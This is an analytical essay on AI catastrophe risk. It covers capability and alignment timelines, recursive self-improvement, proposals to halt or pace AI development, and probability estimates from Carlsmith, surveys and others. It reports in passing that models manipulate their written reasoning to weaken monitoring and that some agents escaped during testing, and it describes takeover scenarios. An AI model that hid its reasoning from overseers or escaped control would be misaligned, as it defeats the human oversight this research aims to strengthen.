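Even if people can learn to align a superintelligence, they have to do so before AI becomes able to escape human control for good. Whether they succeed in time depends on how fast AI is approaching that ability and how fast alignment research is progressing. Suppose that AI would reach that ability in four years at its present pace, and that the remaining alignment work would take six. People could still finish in time by speeding up the alignment work or by slowing AI down.

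Nobody can replace these invented figures with real ones. The level of capability an AI needs to escape control depends on the world's defences as well as on the AI, and researchers have no agreed list of what remains to be done on alignment. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, Barak says his main research aim is to make the "alignment line" steeper, but researchers haven't settled what that line should measure.

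### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. It is the length of task that a model would complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert takes. METR fits a curve to a model's successes and failures, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes an expert time t, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k were 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take an expert less than ten minutes.

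The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a model passes nearly every task, the task length at which it would fail half the time lies beyond most of the data, so a small change in the fitted curve can shift the estimate a lot. METR also has no figures for some strong models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

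METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, so we can't infer much about an AI's ability to run a company or win a war from a long horizon in programming.

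Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one score. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates that allow a rough calculation of its growth. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. Training compute has grown four- or fivefold a year, though there is little data since 2024. Better algorithms have also cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year, which has the same effect as tripling it. With fourfold growth in compute, the index should rise each year by

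6.5 × ln(4 × 3) ≈ 16 points

With fivefold growth in compute, the score rises by about 18 points. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, it would rise by about 7. The actual rise would probably be smaller still, because progress in algorithms has historically depended on more compute for experiments. These figures are useful for comparing one year with another, but nobody knows what score an AI would need to disempower humanity.

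### How fast alignment is improving

Alignment is even harder to measure, because some parts of it can get worse while others improve. For example, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But he also reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading a model's written reasoning, which is its main way of checking models.

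OpenAI has tried to avoid rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that models have no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of it. Pachocki says the method is weakening, partly because models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise those messages. He adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down.

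Pachocki thinks researchers are unlikely to soon find a good theory of how training carries over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI. Until they do, the ability to check whether alignment methods work is, in his view, arguably more important than the methods themselves. If he is right, a model with better audit scores could still be a step backwards if developers had less reason to believe those scores.

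### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Alignment research will have less time if AI accelerates its own development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI.

Some company figures support him. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. On the day it published Pachocki's essay, OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, as Constantin (2026) notes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*. But these figures measure activity, which can grow faster than progress. Workers' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity are lower: 1.4 to 2 times in a METR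 survey of technical workers, and about 4 times at Anthropic. Anthropic also says that AI cannot yet fully build its own successors, and that reaching that point is not inevitable.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when the process would become a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if companies add no more researchers or computers. The intelligence explosion that Good predicted may not happen if each new idea is harder to find than the last. The outcome depends on the strength of the whole feedback loop:

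r × e × c > 1

Here r is how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort, e is how much more effective research becomes when AI improves by one point on Epoch's index, and c is how much improved algorithms raise the index. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1 and c about 6.5, so e must be above 1/6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that e has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, which makes the loop about 0.6 times as strong as it would need to be.

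AI could still speed up research a great deal without reaching that threshold. In a simplified version of the model, feedback multiplies the long-run pace of algorithmic progress by 1/(1 − 6.5e).

| Gain in research productivity per index point | Pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 times |
| 9% | 2.4 times |
| 12% | 4.5 times |
| 14% | 11 times |
| About 15% or more | Keeps accelerating |

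The 9% estimate is therefore only mildly reassuring, especially as Cunningham and colleagues think the true figure has been rising. The estimate is also very rough. They assume that research effort triples each year, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort had grown fivefold a year for the same improvement in algorithms, r would be about 0.7 and the threshold for e would rise to about 22%. The loop could also weaken if AI lacks the judgement to choose good experiments, or if companies run short of computers to test its ideas.

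Automation may not help alignment research as much as it helps the rest of AI research. Pachocki observes that current algorithms generally improve easy-to-measure abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Anthropic's automated researchers did well on faults that already had a score. If much of the remaining alignment work has no such score, automation could improve AI's capabilities faster than its safety.

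### Fast and slow forecasts

Forecasts that seem to disagree about when AI will become dangerous are often about different events.

| Source | What could happen | When | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, September 2026 | A misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers | In 6–12 months | AI keeps accelerating |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | AI makes jumps at least as large as those since 2023 and increasingly drives its own development | In the next few years | Development continues on its current path |
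| Kapoor and Narayanan, 2025 | AI transforms the economy | Over decades | Organisations adopt it at their usual speed |

These predictions could all come true, since agents could hijack computers all over the world while most companies were still deciding how to use AI. None of them is a forecast of when AI will be able to disempower humanity. Amodei runs a company that sells AI and Pachocki directs research at another, so they see results that outsiders don't, but they have commercial reasons to describe their products as powerful.

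One can also extend METR's trend from an assumed horizon of 16 hours for the best model in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach a working month (about 160 hours) in spring 2028 and a working year (2,000 hours) in mid-2030. If it doubles every four months, it will reach them in mid-2027 and autumn 2028. These dates depend on the trend continuing, and they apply to tidy software tasks that a model completes half the time.

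### The case for a halt

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a halt by treaty. The best reason for one is that companies that merely slow down will still reach the dangerous level of ability, perhaps without noticing. U.S. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders also want a ban, and have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

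*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that AI can be built safely. The benefits are a serious consideration because a long halt could cause many deaths like that of Amodei's father, who died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

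In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi points out that Amodei's argument about authoritarian states seems to concern a pause without China. He asks whether Amodei would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei promises to stop if he concludes that AI cannot be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be, or how he would find out if he were wrong. This is a fair criticism, because someone who expects the first critical try to fail cannot rely on learning from experience. A treaty would still need a way to catch cheating, and Amodei is right that this is difficult.

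Barak also considers a pause infeasible, and he doubts that governments would use the time wisely, because they have done so little to prepare for AI so far. A treaty that stopped development would remove the immediate danger even if governments did nothing in the meantime, but they would face the same problem when the treaty ended.

### The case for pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI's abilities without stopping it. An open letter called for this in July 2026, and Pachocki and Amodei each argued for it in September. Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until governments or outside auditors can enforce shared safety standards.

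He thinks the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defence. AI is becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and people may need powerful, aligned AI to secure important systems before someone attacks them. If only careful companies slowed down, they would delay the defenders but not the attackers.

The Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We can't be frightened by Silicon Valley's 'AI brakes' talk", Huxiu, 2026) accuses Pachocki of contradicting himself. He admits that people are losing the ability to monitor AI, but proposes building an automated AI researcher to help solve alignment. He also wants everyone to slow down while OpenAI works on self-improving AI to stay at the frontier. He can consistently want both, just as a country can support disarmament and keep its army until others agree. But Huxiu makes a good practical point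 that OpenAI can work on self-improving AI alone, while a slowdown needs others to agree.

Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. In November he suggested a law that would require risk assessments and independent tests, and would let authorities stop the training or use of models that did not meet safety standards. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to make later models more capable, though they could still use it for some safety work in the meantime.

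The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day version of this wait, which could grow longer over time. How much a wait slows progress depends on how much better the new model is than the old one, which researchers can keep using. If the new model would speed up research by 20%, a 14-day wait delays progress by about 2.3 days and a 90-day wait by 15. If it would double the speed, the delays are 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect while feedback is weak, but it slows progress much more as feedback grows stronger, which is when people would most want it to.

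Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than 100 employees to safety work. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). At 16 to 18 points a year, Epoch's index rises about two points in six weeks. The delay probably slows progress by less than that, because smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and its leaders have proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. But *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, reports that both companies have kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released two in November.

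thezvi supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that they would restrain a company determined to get round them. A company could write a risk report that satisfies the law and reveals little. He also thinks that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

### Political resistance

Companies that want to slow down together need help from governments, because some kinds of coordination may be illegal without it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". But the White House later backed a voluntary accord that, according to Amodei, recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. Democrats are due to take control of Congress in January 2027, which may make a law more likely,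 but Trump could veto it.

The proposal also met resistance in China. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese newspaper, as calling it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Huxiu argues that a slowdown would stop countries that are behind from ever catching up. Amodei gives them some reason for suspicion, since he wants to combine pacing with tighter limits on chip sales to China. He needs those limits to reassure Americans that they can slow down without losing their lead, but the limits also make it harder to persuade China to join.

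Even companies willing to slow down might only delay public releases. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slowdown, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new abilities from the public. Withholding abilities would do little about an AI that escapes during training or testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

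### When extra time helps

Slowing AI progress helps alignment only if researchers can make progress with the models they already have. In the example at the start, AI would reach the dangerous level in four years, and alignment needed six years of work. Halving the pace of AI progress would give researchers eight years. If alignment research continued at its old speed, they would finish with two years to spare. If half of its progress depended on getting new models to study, it would slow to three-quarters of its old speed and finish just in time. If all of it depended on new models, they would complete only four years' worth of work, the same as without the slowdown.

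Under a complete halt, alignment research would take twelve years in the middle case and would never finish in the last. Pachocki gives some reason to expect that alignment research depends at least partly on general progress in AI, since its main advances so far have been closely tied to that progress. For example, nobody could monitor a model's written reasoning until models could reason in writing.

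Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have been almost useless, because studying the alignment risks of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. But people in 2029 might think the models of 2026 were just as uninformative. His argument depends on today's models already having the faults that matter in a superintelligence, or faults similar enough for the lessons to apply.

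A delay would also help more at some points than at others. If researchers learn most from models just short of the dangerous level, people should save most of the delay until then. But they would have to recognise that point when they reached it and be able to slow down quickly. Slowing down earlier wastes some of the time on models that may be too weak to learn much from, but it lets companies and governments practise while a mistake is still survivable.

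## How the steps combine into a probability

People who accept much the same facts about AI put the chance of catastrophe anywhere from a few per cent to near certainty. Part of the difference comes from how they combine the steps. If a catastrophe requires A, B and C all to happen, its probability is

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where P(B | A) means the probability of B given that A has happened. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog used this rule in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, and Harms sets out the estimate in a reply. The blogger lists five ways in which humanity might escape, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed.

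| Way out | Chance it works | Chance it fails | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Ordinary training avoids catastrophic misalignment | 70% | 30% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 30% | 8.1% |
| People see an AI misbehave badly and shut it down | 60% | 40% | 3.2% |
| Superintelligence is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% | 2.6% |

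The blogger considers even 2.6% appallingly high, and adds about 8% for catastrophes in which people misuse AI. None of the figures in the table is extreme. The two alignment rows lower the risk most, from 90% to 8.1%. The last row has much less effect. The blogger originally gave superintelligence a 70% chance of being able to defeat humanity, and increasing this to 80% raised the total only from 2.3% to 2.6%.

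### What dependence does

The 30% in the third row has to be the chance that better methods fail in a world where ordinary training has already failed. That may be a worse world than average. Suppose there is an even chance that alignment is easy, in which case neither approach fails, or hard, in which case each fails 60% of the time. Each approach then fails 30% of the time overall. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment must be hard, so the better methods have a 60% chance of failing too. The risk after three rows becomes

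0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 16.2%

This is twice the blogger's 8.1%, so the final figure also doubles, to 5.2%. The last two rows may also depend on the earlier ones, since an AI that has got past two sets of alignment methods may be good at hiding its misbehaviour. If the chance of a shutdown fell to 30% and the chance that the AI could not win fell to 10%, the final figure would be about 10%.

Dependence can also lower the risk. A visible failure of ordinary training might frighten companies into spending far more on better methods. If that spending cut the better methods' chance of failing to 20%, the risk after three rows would be 5.4%.

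### The objection to multiplying stages

Yudkowsky calls this kind of estimate the "multiple stage fallacy". In 2015, for example, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him about an even chance at each, which made his overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who clears three hurdles is probably stronger than he seemed, so his chance at the fourth is better than even.

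Bentham's Bulldog answers this objection by saying that each figure already assumes the earlier ways out have failed. Harms replies that stating this assumption is not enough, because the blogger trusts better methods partly because of techniques, such as using reinforcement learning to shape an AI's drives, that must already have failed in the row above. Harms would merge the two rows into one with a 91% chance of success. This leaves the product unchanged but makes the claim easier to judge, since someone who accepts 70% twice may hesitate at 91%.

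Another part of the fallacy is that people tend to give every stage a middling probability, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. Yudkowsky also warns that a list may leave out routes to the same result. Harms mentions two such routes. In one, a single rogue AI holds humanity hostage even though most other AIs are aligned. In the other, humans gradually lose control through competition.

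Harms thinks the 60% chance of a shutdown is much too high, because a shutdown requires five things to happen. The AI has to do something frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, defeat it, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. If each had an 80% chance, all five would happen only 33% of the time, and the blogger's total would rise to 4.4%. But this argument also multiplies stages, and people frightened enough to unite against an AI and defeat it would probably be more willing than usual to ban the technology afterwards.

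Harms would rather use two stages: people might not build superintelligence, or they might build it and be fine. He puts a ban after a frightening incident in the first stage, because Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis is about what happens if someone does build it. This choice affects how optimistic the blogger looks, since the blogger's figures give a 2.9% risk if someone builds superintelligence, but 7.2% if someone builds it and nobody shuts it down. Harms considers anyone who puts the first figure below 5% overconfident or uninformed.

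These objections give good reason to think that 2.6% is several times too low. They do not bring the estimate anywhere near 100%.

### The opposite error

For five stages to give a 95% probability of catastrophe, each would need a probability of about 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares can avoid this requirement by breaking survival, rather than catastrophe, into steps. Soares has argued that many things must go right for humanity to survive. For example, developers might have to find an alignment method that works, use it in every dangerous system, keep it working as AI improves, stop thieves from copying the AI, and do all this in time. If each of these five steps had a 60% chance, humanity's chance of survival would be only about 7.8%.

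The same rule therefore gives a 2.6% risk from one list and a 92% risk from the other. The blogger's table assumes that any one success would save humanity, while the survival list assumes that every step has to go well. The disagreement is about which assumption describes the world better, and multiplication can't settle that. Harms gives a deliberately bad example of a survival list, in which someone guesses that humanity has a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years. The chance of catastrophe then comes to 63%, although the person may know nothing about most of those years.

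A vivid story can also make a catastrophe seem more certain than it is. Each added detail, such as how an AI escapes or which weapon it builds, makes the story more convincing but less probable, because one more thing has to happen. A catastrophe could still be very likely if nearly every other story ended in one too. Confidence in that has to come from a reason why they would all end that way, as in the chess example, rather than from the story itself.

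Harms guesses that Yudkowsky would put the chance of catastrophe at about 99% if someone built a strong superintelligence without any breakthrough in alignment, but says Yudkowsky does not stand behind any such number. Because this figure is conditional, someone who accepted it but saw an even chance that a breakthrough or a lasting ban would prevent a catastrophe would put the overall risk at about 50%. Harms also thinks that non-expert readers should not become as confident as Yudkowsky and Soares after reading one short book.

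### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the most detailed estimate of this kind, for the chance that AI would permanently disempower practically all of humanity by 2070. Its reviewers assigned their own probabilities to the same premises. They included the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel, Thorstad, and Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*.

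| Premise, given those above it | Thorstad | Garfinkel | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI that plans and understands power | 75% | 30% | 65% | 65% | 77% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 20% | 80% | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 0.1% | 15% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
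| AI in use seeks power and does over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% | 90% |
| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 0.5% | 30% | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 98% | 75% | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.00002% | 0.4% | 5% | 30% | 44% |

Kokotajlo, who shares the worry about multiplying stages, gave an overall estimate of 65% instead of 44%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for routes his premises leave out. By May 2022 his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

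He warns readers not to rely much on the numbers. His result ranged from about 1% to 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his main estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. To check whether the number of premises had biased him, he regrouped the six into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew his earlier answer. He also points out that using very few premises can hide how many things have to happen.

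For the sceptics in the table, the premise that matters most is whether safe AI is much harder to build. If Garfinkel adopted Carlsmith's figure for that premise alone, his estimate would rise from 0.4% to 1.1%, a bigger increase than he would get from adopting Carlsmith's figure for any other premise. For Lifland and Kokotajlo, the premise that matters most is whether a very costly failure would grow until people lost control for good. Using Carlsmith's figure for that premise would cut the product of Kokotajlo's probabilities from 44% to 18%.

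Alignment is the largest source of the difference between Bentham's Bulldog's estimate and Yudkowsky's. If the blogger became certain that both kinds of alignment method would fail, the blogger's estimate would rise from 2.6% to 29%. Yudkowsky's near certainty would fall to about 9% if he accepted the blogger's figures for alignment. The date of arrival matters less. Raising Carlsmith's first premise from 65% to 95%, to reflect how quickly AI has improved since 2021, increases his original estimate only from 5% to 7.5%.

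### What surveys have found

Surveys avoid multiplication by asking people directly for the overall probability, but the result depends on the question and on who replies. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey randomly assigned researchers to different versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years. All three versions had a median of 5% or 10%.

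Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the survey's framing of its question. Framing can matter. When researchers in 2023 asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%, but when they asked for it as "one in" some number, the median was about 750,000 times lower. The AI Impacts versions produced similar answers, which suggests that small changes of wording matter little, but all of them asked people to think about extinction.

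The more recent surveys measured different things.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, with no date | 5% |
| 59 people attending a summit on existential risk, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Panel of AI experts, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid |

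Most people at the summit work on such risks because they already thought them serious. Selection probably also explains much of why *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found a high median, about 50%, among people who came to a talk at Harvard. The expert panel's figures are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They exclude a takeover in which few people die, but include a disaster that 85% of people survive. These experts' estimates vary fivefold with the speed of progress, partly because slower progress gives society longer to adapt.

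Estimates are much higher when less damage counts as a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 risks from AI more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030. But a catastrophe in that survey could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and some hurricanes have caused more than $100 billion in damage. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) reported how 241 language models answered the researchers' question. The models learned from human writing about AI risk, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

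Other surveys cover what people want to do about the risk. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), most of the national security experts surveyed thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached or passed the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. People whose estimates are quite low can still hold these views, since a 5% chance of extinction is far more than most would accept.

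Well-known individual estimates are just as hard to compare:

- Hubinger puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026)
- Hinton calls 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but adds that nobody knows how to estimate it, as International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports.
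- Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says about 50% without giving a date, while Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Both figures appear in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026)

Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment. He thought current models were better aligned than he had expected. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research considers effort the largest factor. He thinks political will for international coordination and heavy spending on safety could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7%.

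Debate alone may not bring the camps together. The Forecasting Research Institute gathered 22 forecasters and experts to find out why they disagreed about AI risk. The concerned and sceptical groups were about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and neither moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be settled soon and might change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found was expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.
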